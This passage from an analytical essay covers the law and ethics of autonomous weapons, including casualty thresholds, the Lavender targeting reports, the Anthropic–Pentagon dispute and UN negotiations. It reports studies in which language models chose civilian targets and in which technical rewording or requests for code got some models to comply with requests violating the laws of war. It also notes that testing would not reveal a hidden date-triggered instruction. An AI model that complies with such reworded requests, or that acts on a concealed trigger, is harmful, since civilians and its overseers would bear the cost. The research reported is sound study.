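Programmers also have to decide whom to count. The eight people in the trucks have a 4 per cent chance of being civilians, so including them adds 0.32 to expected civilian deaths. If the limit were exactly three, a program that counted only the people at the bus stop would attack, but one that also counted the people in the trucks would not. A government minister who had approved the limit could easily miss an error like this.

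### Casualty thresholds in Iraq and Gaza

Real armies have set casualty thresholds for human commanders. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American air commanders needed approval from the defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, for any strike they thought likely to kill more than 30 civilians. Strikes above the threshold were not forbidden, and Michael Gordon of the New York Times reported that July that commanders had proposed more than 50 of them and Rumsfeld had approved them all. In 2016, USA Today, citing Pentagon officials, reported that American forces fighting Islamic State in some areas of Iraq and Syria could carry out strikes that might kill up to ten civilians.

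Reports about Israel's war in Gaza give higher figures for less important targets. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham quoted unnamed Israeli intelligence officers in +972 Magazine as saying that, during the first weeks of the war, the army had accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior Hamas fighter, and more than 100 in strikes on some senior commanders. That December the New York Times reported that an order issued on 7 October 2023 had let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that endangered up to 20 civilians. Before that, many strikes could go ahead only if no civilians would be hurt.

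The Israeli army told the New York Times that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack but its forces followed the law. Responding to Abraham's report, it said it assessed the expected military advantage and civilian harm of each strike individually and did not carry out strikes whose expected harm was excessive. An army could assess every strike individually and still have a ceiling on civilian harm. The officers were anonymous, and nobody outside the army can check the order, but two newsrooms arrived at much the same figure.

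Abraham's sources also said that a system called Lavender rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. One source said its training data included civil defence workers because the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely. Others said that the number of people marked as targets depended on where the army set the cut-off, and that officers sometimes spent about 20 seconds checking a name. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists and described Lavender as a database for comparing intelligence sources.

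On either account, people still approved the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon. In the 2012 interview, Matthias had told Reisener and Lehr that a human in the loop was only a diversion, because the situation gives that person no interest in contradicting the machine. That is a fair description of an officer with 20 seconds and a long list of names, but it is too sweeping, since an officer with an hour and the authority to refuse could stop a bad strike.

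Noto La Diega (2018), in *The Artificial Conscience of Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, imagines a rule that allows a strike on a terrorist if there are fewer than ten children around him. He asks who would have the legitimacy to decide once and for all that one terrorist is worth nine children. Commanders already make such decisions, but they decide about a particular man in a particular house and may decide differently the next day. Whoever writes the rule decides in advance, knowing nothing about the children it will affect. That difference remains even if, as an officer could argue, a published number would at least be open to criticism.

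### Writing the owner's ethics into the robot

Governments usually present their settings as a way to carry out the law. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher in Nairobi, proposed openly writing the owner's preferences into the weapon. Under his safety protocol, an autonomous weapon may attack only after it has fully verified that the attack complies with the laws of war, the rules of engagement, the "Ethics of Owner" and the "Worldview of Owner". He thinks such a weapon can be only as ethical as its owner.

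The protocol turns sensor readings into a record called a codified key. The key classifies the target as hostile, friendly, neutral or undetermined and gives its assumed value, which may include "human life value". It triggers one of fourteen switching rules. One rule prevents an attack that the laws of war or rules of engagement forbid. Another invites a human operator to carry out an attack that is merely not forbidden. Others abort an attack after a mistake, such as when a missile is approaching a man who seems to be planting a bomb and its sensors detect a toddler playing marbles.

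None of the fourteen rules mentions the owner's ethics. The owner's outlook enters earlier, when the weapon starts looking for targets on the basis of its "world view" and then labels them. An owner who regards every member of an ethnic group as hostile would not need to override the legal test, because his robot would apply it to people it had already labelled as enemies. The owner's ethics could do little harm if it were only an extra test. An attack has to pass all four tests, so a scrupulous owner's robot would fire less often, and even a cruel owner's robot would still have to obey the laws of war.

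Musandu openly makes one side's moral preferences part of the robot's specification, whereas Arkin's critics had to argue that his governor carried such preferences. Musandu also leaves judgments of military necessity to the people who deploy the weapon, because he thinks a machine that made them would be making military decisions for its own benefit. This keeps those people responsible but doesn't protect anyone they have decided to kill.

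Noto La Diega considers a similar idea for civilian machines, in which a driverless car could learn its owner's values so that no programmer would impose his own. He calls it "imperialistic" to choose one set of values and embed it in machines sold worldwide, and customised ethics would avoid this. But he thinks the method fails in war, because nobody would know whose values the machine should learn. His example is a decision whether to kill 600 civilians to hit 14 al-Qaeda leaders, or about 43 civilians for each leader.

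Cars and weapons differ less than he suggests, since a car that has learned a selfish owner's values may run over a pedestrian who never agreed to them. But a car's owner usually sits in it and shares the danger, and the same courts protect him and the pedestrian, whereas the owner of an armed robot may be a thousand miles from the 600 civilians, whose courts cannot reach him.

Noto La Diega also uses an argument from Hans Kelsen, the Austrian legal philosopher who insisted on separating law from morality. If only just law counts as law, every legal system in force seems morally justified. An army gains the same unearned approval when it calls its robot ethical because the robot follows orders and law. This is a good reason to avoid the word "ethical", but not to remove the rules.

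### When a supplier has preferences of its own

The company that supplies the software may also have moral preferences. In 2026 such preferences led to a lawsuit between the American government and Anthropic, an AI company whose language model, Claude, can answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. The facts here come mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which treats them as undisputed. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". These limits were purely contractual, as Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

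In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given how grave a mistake might be. The company also said dropping the limits would contradict its "deeply held values". At a meeting in February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said the Pentagon had other suppliers, who would never hold a veto over it.

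Anthropic refused again two days later. President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

The government makes a respectable democratic argument. Voters can't remove the head of a software company as they can a president, and it would be alarming if a supplier could decide which wars a country may fight. But Anthropic was declining to sell something, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. One company's refusal becomes a veto only if no competitor will do the work. Limits a company hid inside the model would be more objectionable than limits in a contract, because an official can read the contract before signing it.

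"All lawful uses" is a less neutral standard than it sounds, because the state that wants to use the model also decides, at least at first, what is lawful. The disputes over direct participation and doubt show that this can give a government a lot of discretion. Anthropic's terms would have forbidden some attacks that a government lawyer might approve.

The restriction on surveillance covers only Americans, while the one on autonomous warfare would protect people anywhere, including an enemy truck driver. He had no more influence over Anthropic than over the Pentagon, but the protection, like that of other prohibitions, would not depend on his consent.

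In August 2026 the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, but accepted that the Pentagon may choose its own supplier. According to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*, the Pentagon planned to finish phasing out the company's products by 30 September.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a second designation, made under a different statute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the majority did not require hostile intent. The majority found the government's fear reasonable because Claude had refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency, and because Anthropic had said that a possible military operation would violate its terms.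 The dissenting judge thought the statute required malice. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Krumins and Ligon 2026, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed similar rulings before.

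The ruling could affect weapons beyond this contract. Seventeen former national security officials told the court that companies cannot promise to develop AI safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could get them blacklisted, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. If they are right, suppliers will offer fewer restrictions of their own, and only the state's preferences will be built into the weapons.

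### What language models do with the laws of war

Unlike Arkin's governor, which contained rules that somebody had written down, a language model has tendencies that come from its training, and its makers may not know about them until someone tests it. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) ran 90 simulated crises in which GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and Llama 3.1 chose targets over several turns. All three sometimes chose civilian objects. Llama chose between three and four per simulation on average, and Gemini fewer than one. The models also accepted more civilian deaths as a crisis went on.

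An army that installed one of these models would acquire a casualty threshold that nobody in the army had set. Its choice of supplier would partly determine how many civilians it endangered, even if it compared only price and speed. The simulations were artificial, and newer models have since replaced all three, so the figures are weak evidence about the software an army would buy today. The differences between the models are harder to dismiss, because all three faced the same task and could draw on the same published law.

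Mavi and colleagues (2025), in *From Rogue to Safe AI*, gave eight models requests that plainly violated the laws of war. Most models refused most requests, but some complied when requests used technical wording or asked for computer code. A standard safety instruction improved most models' explanations for refusing. This is encouraging, but whoever operates the system can replace that instruction.

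The two studies measure different abilities. A model may refuse a blunt request to bomb a school and still target a civilian power station halfway through a long exercise. It can refuse the request by applying a rule as written, but deciding whether to strike the power station requires a judgment about military advantage, and states disagree about such judgments too.

### The same mistake in every robot

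Different soldiers make different mistakes. If one mistakes an irrigation pipe for a rocket launcher, another may recognise it, perhaps because he grew up on a farm. A thousand robots with the same software will probably all make the same mistake, and may repeat it throughout the planting season before anyone notices.

Matthias himself gave part of the reply when he told Reisener and Lehr that a machine responds to correction much better than a person does. Five years in prison may not improve a criminal, but reprogramming can reliably stop a machine from repeating a particular error, so a single update could protect every farmer with a pipe.

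However, the update can't be made until someone reports the error. An army soon learns when a robot shoots one of its own soldiers, but it may never learn that the robot killed a farmer behind enemy lines, or it may record him as a fighter. Errors that harm the robot's own side will therefore tend to be corrected first, even if nobody intends this.

Strict obedience can also change the effect of a casualty threshold. A human commander who may accept five civilian deaths can decide that a particular convoy isn't worth even one. Arkin's governor approves any attack that passes its checks, so in such a robot Brenna's and Arden's limits would become standing decisions to kill up to two or five civilians whenever a suitable convoy appeared. Defenders of robots point out that armies already impose limits on soldiers, but armies also rely on soldiers not to do everything they are permitted to do.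 To reproduce some of this restraint, a programmer would have to deliberately set lower limits.

### Secret code and people who answer for it

Matthias asked Reisener and Lehr who had ever read and approved a robot's code. He also asked whether the public could see it, and whether the enemy could, since the enemy has an interest in being treated morally. He knew of no plan that would let either of them see it.

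Rules of engagement are secret too, so robots do not create this problem. Some secrecy can also protect civilians. If an enemy knew that Arden's robots were allowed to kill up to five civilians in an attack, he could keep six beside every truck. Code also has an advantage over a soldier's judgment, because inspectors can test it on ten thousand simulated convoys before it is used against a real one.

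Those inspectors will normally work for the government that owns the robot. Musandu thinks that anyone else would have to capture the weapon, take it apart, decompile its software and test it to find out whether it complies with the laws of war. By then it may have been in use for months.

Testing also works better on explicit rules than on trained networks. An inspector can read the governor's rule about hospitals and prove that no obligation overrides it, but cannot read a trained network in the same way to find out what it would identify as a hospital. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in the Anthropic case, Judge Neomi Rao called the company's technology "a fundamental black box" and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it was still unpredictable. The judges were discussing a danger to the Pentagon, but the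 people a weapon might hit have more reason to worry.

Noto La Diega compares programmers with legislators. Legislators usually choose values in public and answer for them afterwards, while programmers choose in private, and many work for a few companies that answer to no outside body. The comparison is a little unfair, because parliaments don't vote on casualty thresholds for pilots either. A robot could improve on current practice if its software recorded who set each threshold and when.

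Matthias's earlier work concerned cases where nobody could fairly take the blame. He compared a learning machine that does something unforeseeable with an earthquake that destroys a properly constructed building. He suggested that, for civil damages, the law could treat the machine as responsible and have its insurance pay, much as a company pays damages that its chief executive does not personally owe. Such insurance could compensate the family of a farmer whom a robot had mistaken for a soldier.

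It would be the wrong answer for the people at the bus stop. The robot killed them, and this was foreseeable because Arden had decided in advance that five such deaths were acceptable. Whoever made that decision can be asked to defend it, and an insurance payment should not let him avoid doing so.

### Robots that refuse orders

Soldiers sometimes refuse orders. Matthias reminded Reisener and Lehr that some Germans saved lives by disobeying under the Third Reich, and that some soldiers in the Arab uprisings of 2011 would not shoot at their fellow citizens. He thought obedient robots would have made both situations far worse. Even a government that never faces an election has to consider whether its troops will obey, and a robot army would free it from that worry.

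This danger mostly concerns people on the robot owner's own side, whom soldiers are most reluctant to shoot. Soldiers are less reluctant to shoot an enemy farmer, whom they may hate or fear. Most soldiers also obey most orders, including terrible ones, so an army of heroes is the wrong comparison for robots. But even a single pilot who refuses can save the people on a street, and a platoon's refusal may encourage others to refuse.

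Defenders of robots reply that a machine could refuse as well. Grimal and Pollard, in *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, propose "robot rules of engagement" for a future AI that can reject a human command. The AI would keep checking the target and whether the attack is proportionate. It would also reject some lawful orders if it found that they resulted from human error, and Grimal and Pollard want it to look for motives such as revenge and self-preservation. They compare it with the system that stops a pilot from stalling an aircraft, though they acknowledge that a faulty one led to the grounding of the Boeing 737 Max.

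The proposal assumes machines far more capable than Arkin's governor, whose decision-making Grimal and Pollard are willing to call conscious. It also requires deciding which orders a robot should refuse, and countries disagree about that. Grimal and Pollard report that an American soldier may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, whereas in Germany an order must be compatible with human dignity and useful to the service. A robot built to the German standard might refuse an order that an American robot would carry out. So the power to refuse would reflect one country's preferences, as the thresholds do.

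A government can also remove a refusal that it has programmed into a robot, even the night before an attack. It can threaten a soldier with prison or replace him, but it cannot delete his objection. A robot's refusal therefore protects people better against a rogue officer who cannot change the code than against the government that controls it.

A government may not want a robot that can refuse. In the Anthropic case, the Pentagon expressed concern that lives might be lost if an AI model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the appeals court found that concern reasonable. Soldiers who depend on the machine have good reason to share it. But a robot can refuse to bomb the bus stop only if it is able to refuse during an operation.

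## Proposals for rules that opponents could share

Even if a robot can refuse to bomb the bus stop, its owner sets the terms on which it refuses. The people waiting there would be safer if the refusal came from a rule that both sides recognised. Diplomats, lawyers and philosophers have suggested several ways to create such rules. Each suggestion can fairly be judged by whether an enemy, or someone outside the war, would have reason to treat the robot's rules as more than its owner's orders.

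### What the negotiators have agreed

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty. Its 128 parties include Russia, Ukraine, Israel, China and the United States. States add protocols to it for particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Because they decide by consensus, rival powers can take part without risk of being outvoted, but any one of them can block a decision.

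In 2023 the parties asked a group of government experts to draft elements of an "instrument", which may or may not be a treaty. The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026. Its Dutch chairman summarised the report a few days later at a meeting recorded in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an unofficial machine transcript. The elements define lethal autonomous weapons and confirm that the laws of war apply to them. They also require human control and judgment to ensure compliance with the law, and call for measures to reduce risks and keep people accountable.

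The definition covers systems that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, find it too broad, because it can include a system that targets only objects if debris from them could kill people in a town. But a state with a narrow definition could accept almost any ban without giving anything up. Britain once reserved the word "autonomous" for machines that understood a commander's higher-level intent, and so could say that it had no fully autonomous weapons and did not intend to develop any.

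Reaching consensus required concessions that some states criticized. Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama regretted that the text lacked practical guidance on applying human judgment and did not address ethical considerations.

### Two tiers of rules

Many of the states that want a treaty favour two tiers, with a ban on some autonomous weapons and limits on the rest. Deciding which weapons to ban is harder than setting the limits, which might restrict the kinds of target a weapon may attack, the area it may search and how long it may operate.

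In the narrowest version, states would ban only weapons that nobody could use without breaking the laws of war. An enemy could readily accept this ban, since such weapons are already unlawful. But the two countries, Arden and Brenna, would still have different casualty thresholds.

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons whose effects people cannot adequately predict or control, and also those that target human beings directly. Under the second ban, a robot would not need a certainty threshold for telling a fighter from a shepherd, or labeled training data to teach it the difference. Both sides could understand the rule in the same way without sharing a definition of a combatant.

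The ban would give less protection to the driver of a supply truck. If the robot attacks the truck as a military object, the robot's owner can say that it did not target the driver. The driver would have to rely on the limits in the other tier, where governments would again have to agree on what counts as acceptable harm.

### The votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly has no consensus rule, so its votes show how many governments want to go further. In 2023 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, approved a first resolution on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions, according to the UN's *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. The full Assembly passed another resolution in 2024 by 166 votes to 3, with 15 abstentions, according to the UN's *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*.

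The UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) affirms that international law, including the laws of war and human rights law, applies to these weapons. It passed the committee by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions (Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025)), and the Assembly by 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions.

On 29 October 2026 the committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, for a resolution urging states to negotiate rules. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* lists the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus as voting against, and China, Iran and Saudi Arabia among those abstaining. The United States had voted for the 2023 and 2024 resolutions.

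These resolutions are not legally binding. The 163 governments that voted for them include many pairs of rivals, so it is hard to call the demand for new rules the morality of one alliance. But some of the leading developers of these weapons, including Russia and the United States, voted against them, so the resolutions do little for a soldier facing a Russian or American robot.

### Whether existing law is enough

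At the September meeting, Russia said that the laws of war already apply fully to weapons that use AI and that it saw no convincing argument for further restrictions. Like Arkin, it expects autonomous weapons to reduce the harm war does to civilians. The United States accepts that work remains, but it wants experts to explain how existing rules apply and states to voluntarily exchange accounts of their practice. India warned against stigmatising new technology and said that states face different security situations.

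There are serious arguments for this position. Distinction and proportionality apply to any weapon an army uses, including new ones. A ban based on the faults of today's machines might rule out a later machine that would kill fewer civilians. Negotiators who need everyone's consent may also produce text weaker than existing law, and governments could then cite that text as the proper standard for robots. Panama evidently saw this danger, since it insisted that nobody may interpret the agreed elements in a way that conflicts with existing obligations.

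Existing law also does well on part of the test, since no new treaty is needed for an enemy to recognise the prohibition on attacking hospitals. The problem is that states can interpret the law differently. Russia accepts that humans must control these weapons but wants each state to choose the form of control. A robot's owner would then make the decisions that worry critics of one-sided rules, such as how much certainty the robot needs.

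Austria put the opposing case at the same meeting, calling for a protocol to prevent "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" from undermining the law. A treaty could do this if it set rules that software can apply, such as a ban on targeting people or a maximum time that a weapon may search for targets. If it only required "appropriate" control, states could disagree about that word as they now disagree about "excessive" harm.

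Even rules that all opponents shared would not satisfy some governments, because they object to leaving decisions to kill or harm people to a machine. After the 2023 vote, the First Committee heard that an algorithm might determine what is legal under the laws of war but could never determine what is ethical. Egypt's representative said that an algorithm must not be in full control of such decisions.

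### The November 2026 review conference

The parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, demanding that observers speak only at the end of the session. No other state supported this, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed opening treaty negotiations (Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026)). About 100 countries wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them (The News International's *'Killer robots': Nations agree to talks on new rules within two years* (2026)). The United States had suggested a five-year process leading to a non-binding instrument.

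Early on 21 November the conference agreed to two more years of work. The experts may now develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be a binding protocol, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). Their old mandate covered only elements of an instrument. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the decision a "significant achievement", though the Secretary-General had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. In 2028 the experts could still recommend guidelines that no state has to follow.

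LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine was among the states that supported a protocol on autonomous weapons or were open to one. Russia and Ukraine, which are at war, therefore took opposite sides on the rules for their robots.

A group of states could instead propose a protocol in writing under Article 8 of the convention. If a majority of the parties agree, the UN must convene a negotiating conference open to all states. Stop Killer Robots (2026), an international campaign, puts that majority at 65 or more. Russia could not stop the conference from meeting. But Article 8 requires the conference to adopt a protocol in the same manner as the convention itself, which states adopted by consensus, so Russia might still be able to veto the protocol.

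Even a successful protocol might not protect the people who most need it. Under Article 7 of the convention, a state that joins a protocol owes its duties to other members, and to an outsider only if the outsider also accepts and applies the protocol. If Ukraine joined and Russia did not, the protocol would not legally oblige Ukraine to keep its robots from targeting Russian soldiers. This rule is close to Mavrodes's version of the agreement view. By contrast, members of the Mine Ban Treaty promise never to use anti-personnel mines under any circumstances, whoever the enemy is. Negotiators would have to include the same kind of promise if they wanted their rules to protect an enemy that had rejected them.

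### Reviews by the weapon's owner

Many governments say they can prevent unlawful robots by checking their own weapons. Article 36 of Protocol I obliges each party to determine whether a new weapon would break international law in some or all circumstances. The duty begins when the state studies or develops the weapon, so a review can stop a bad design before anyone builds it. The United States, which is not a party, reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

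The US Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons adds further checks. Lundgren and Wood, writing in November 2026, still quote the January 2023 version. The directive's definition of an autonomous weapon includes systems that a supervisor could override. It requires realistic testing and designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before use, with exceptions that include some supervised defences against incoming missiles. The deputy defence secretary can waive this review when the military need is urgent.

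These checks can protect the enemy's civilians. A lawyer who rejects a robot because it cannot recognise an ambulance protects the people inside, even if she works for the other side. As with other prohibitions, the owner can adopt a review without the enemy's consent.

But the review doesn't resolve the objection that the robot follows one side's rules. The reviewer applies her own government's reading of the law, so Arden's robot would pass in Arden but might fail in Brenna. She also considers only the law that binds her state. Before Poland left the Mine Ban Treaty, a Polish reviewer had to reject a new anti-personnel mine, and now she might not have to. The state need not publish her findings, so an opponent usually cannot tell whether she approved the robot, rejected it or never saw it. Reviewers also don't normally decide which convoys an approved robot must attack on a given day.

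Reviews are difficult to time because a robot may receive a software update a week after it passes, whereas a rifle stays much the same. In September the expert group had not agreed when a state must review a modified weapon again, and both the United States and France wanted more work on the question. France also wanted to discuss limits on a system's ability to change the parameters of its own mission. If a robot could widen its search area after the review, the weapon in use would differ from the one the lawyers approved.

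### Declarations and summits

In February 2023 the United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. Governments that endorse it say they will use military AI in line with their legal obligations, review its legality, have senior officials oversee important applications, and be able to switch off systems that behave unexpectedly. By late November 2024 the State Department listed 58 endorsing states, which did not include Russia or China.

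The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on responsible military AI. About 60 governments, including the United States and China, endorsed a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. The hosts had not invited Russia. A similar number of governments endorsed a more detailed blueprint in Seoul in 2024, but China did not. At the third summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 governments present signed the final document, and neither the United States nor China did.

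Such commitments can be useful. States can agree on them faster than on treaties. Armies that promise to record how they tested a system may find faults they would have missed, and allies can compare their procedures. But the American declaration is, by its own terms, not legally binding, so unlike France's promise to stop nuclear tests, it creates no legal duty. An enemy can quote it to embarrass a signatory but has no legal right to demand compliance.

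A change of government can also end political support for a declaration. In 2025 the United States voted against a General Assembly resolution that did little more than arrange informal exchanges on military AI. The resolution passed 167 to 5, and the UN's *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) lists Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi as the other opponents.

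### Outside designers and open code

Matthias wanted outside designers and public code, and he wanted the whole program to have democratic legitimacy. Otherwise, he told Reisener and Lehr, unknown programmers in a secret laboratory would decide who lives and dies.

Democratic legitimacy and impartiality can conflict. If Arden's parliament debates and approves the robot's casualty threshold, Arden's voters have authorised it, but the people at a Brennan bus stop had no vote. A committee of neutral experts might treat both sides more fairly, but neither country's citizens would have elected it. A software company such as Anthropic is also outside the military, but its owners and customers may all be on one side. The neutral committee seems better for giving an enemy reason to recognise the rules. The Geneva Conventions provide a precedent called the protecting power, a neutral state that looks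 after one belligerent's interests in dealings with the other. Governments have seldom used it.

An army could reasonably refuse to show its enemy everything. If Brenna had the code that Arden's robots use to recognise ambulances, its engineers could search for a paint pattern that made the robots mistake a rocket launcher for one. The disguise would help Brenna's army, but it would endanger real ambulances once Arden's commanders stopped trusting the software.

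Some parts of the code are riskier to publish than others. Publishing the prohibition on attacking hospitals reveals almost nothing, because the law is already public. If the army publishes its casualty threshold, an enemy can work out how many people to keep beside each truck. Publishing the recognition software is the most dangerous. But an owner's preferences have the most influence on the threshold and the recognition software. An army might therefore publish the prohibitions and let neutral inspectors examine the rest in confidence. The enemy would then have to trust the inspectors, which is easier than trusting the army.

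Matthias himself pointed out that even if the written rules are good, someone must show that the machine follows them. Suppose the inspectors run n independent tests and see no violation. If the true chance of a violation is p in each test, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5 per cent when p is roughly 3/n. After 10,000 clean tests, they can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3 in 10,000, which would still allow up to about 30 violations in 100,000 similar encounters. This limit holds only if the tests resemble the war, and the tests would not reveal a hidden instruction that changes the robot's behaviour on a date the inspectors did not try.

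They would also need to know that the robot in the field runs the software they examined. Before the war, the army could give a neutral body a cryptographic hash of the software, which is a short fingerprint computed from a file. A tribunal could later ask for the code and check that it matched. This would expose an army that handed over a cleaned-up version, provided that the hash covered every setting and update. But a match would not prove that the robot that attacked the bus stop was running that code. Proving that would require tamper-resistant hardware, records that survive the attack, and an army willing to surrender them.

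At present, outsiders often cannot establish much simpler facts. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) points out that public information does not always show how far people were involved in a particular attack. Before the conference, some experts said that there was no evidence of fully autonomous lethal weapons in use, while activists said that armies had already deployed them. Inspectors would first have to determine which weapons to inspect.

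### A small core of prohibitions

Under a more modest proposal that requires less trust, programmers would give the robot only the prohibitions that nearly every state accepts, such as those protecting hospitals and people who have surrendered. They would leave out any obligation to fire, and an accountable person would decide whether to attack.

This design would replace the obligations in the formula for Arkin's ethical governor with a human decision, H. The weapon could fire only if

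D ∧ ¬(F₁ ∨ … ∨ Fₘ) ∧ H

is true, where D again means adequate identification and the F's are the shared prohibitions. H means that a named person has approved this attack on this target. The person could not override the prohibitions, and the software could not supply the approval.

The prohibitions do well on the test because an enemy already recognises them, and they would protect him even if he did not. H gives the truck driver no reason to accept his own death, but it gives his family, his government or a court someone who must explain why the truck was a target and why the harm was not excessive. That person might answer only to his own country's courts, which could be lenient, but they could at least question him about his reasons.

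If H covers one identified target, the machine is no longer an autonomous weapon, because a human has selected what it attacks. Armies that want autonomy will see this as the main drawback. Matthias described to Reisener and Lehr a robot that detects a muzzle flash and immediately fires back at the same spot, which would make no sense if a human had to approve each shot. Jamming is a similar problem, because it cuts the link between a drone and its operator. The operator could partly solve this by approving a particular target, such as a bridge, before launch. There is also a good case for an exception when a ship is under missile attack, since the missiles have nobody on board and the sailors may have only seconds. The case for excepting the muzzle-flash robot is much weaker, because it fires at a person, who may be a frightened farmer.

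The shared prohibitions also still need thresholds. If a man appears to be surrendering, the robot's software needs a figure for how likely that must be before it holds fire, and his enemy will choose it. The programmer could make the robot hold fire whenever there was real doubt. The enemy could hardly resent that, but some fighters would exploit it by pretending to surrender. Doing so in order to kill is already a war crime, and losing a machine is less serious for the robot's owner than losing a soldier, but the deception could also endanger the platoon behind the robot.

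The proposal would also fail if people treated the core as a complete test of an attack. A robot that checks only a few prohibitions may approve a strike that breaks other rules, such as proportionality. This design leaves proportionality to the person who gives H, who therefore needs the authority to refuse and enough time and information to judge the harm.

The elements that states agreed on in September could accommodate such a design, since they require human control and judgment. But Italy told the meeting that people may exercise control and judgment "directly or indirectly". A general who approves attacks on every convoy in a province for the next month has exercised judgment indirectly, and his approval works much like the obligation of Arkin's simulated aircraft to engage enemy convoys.
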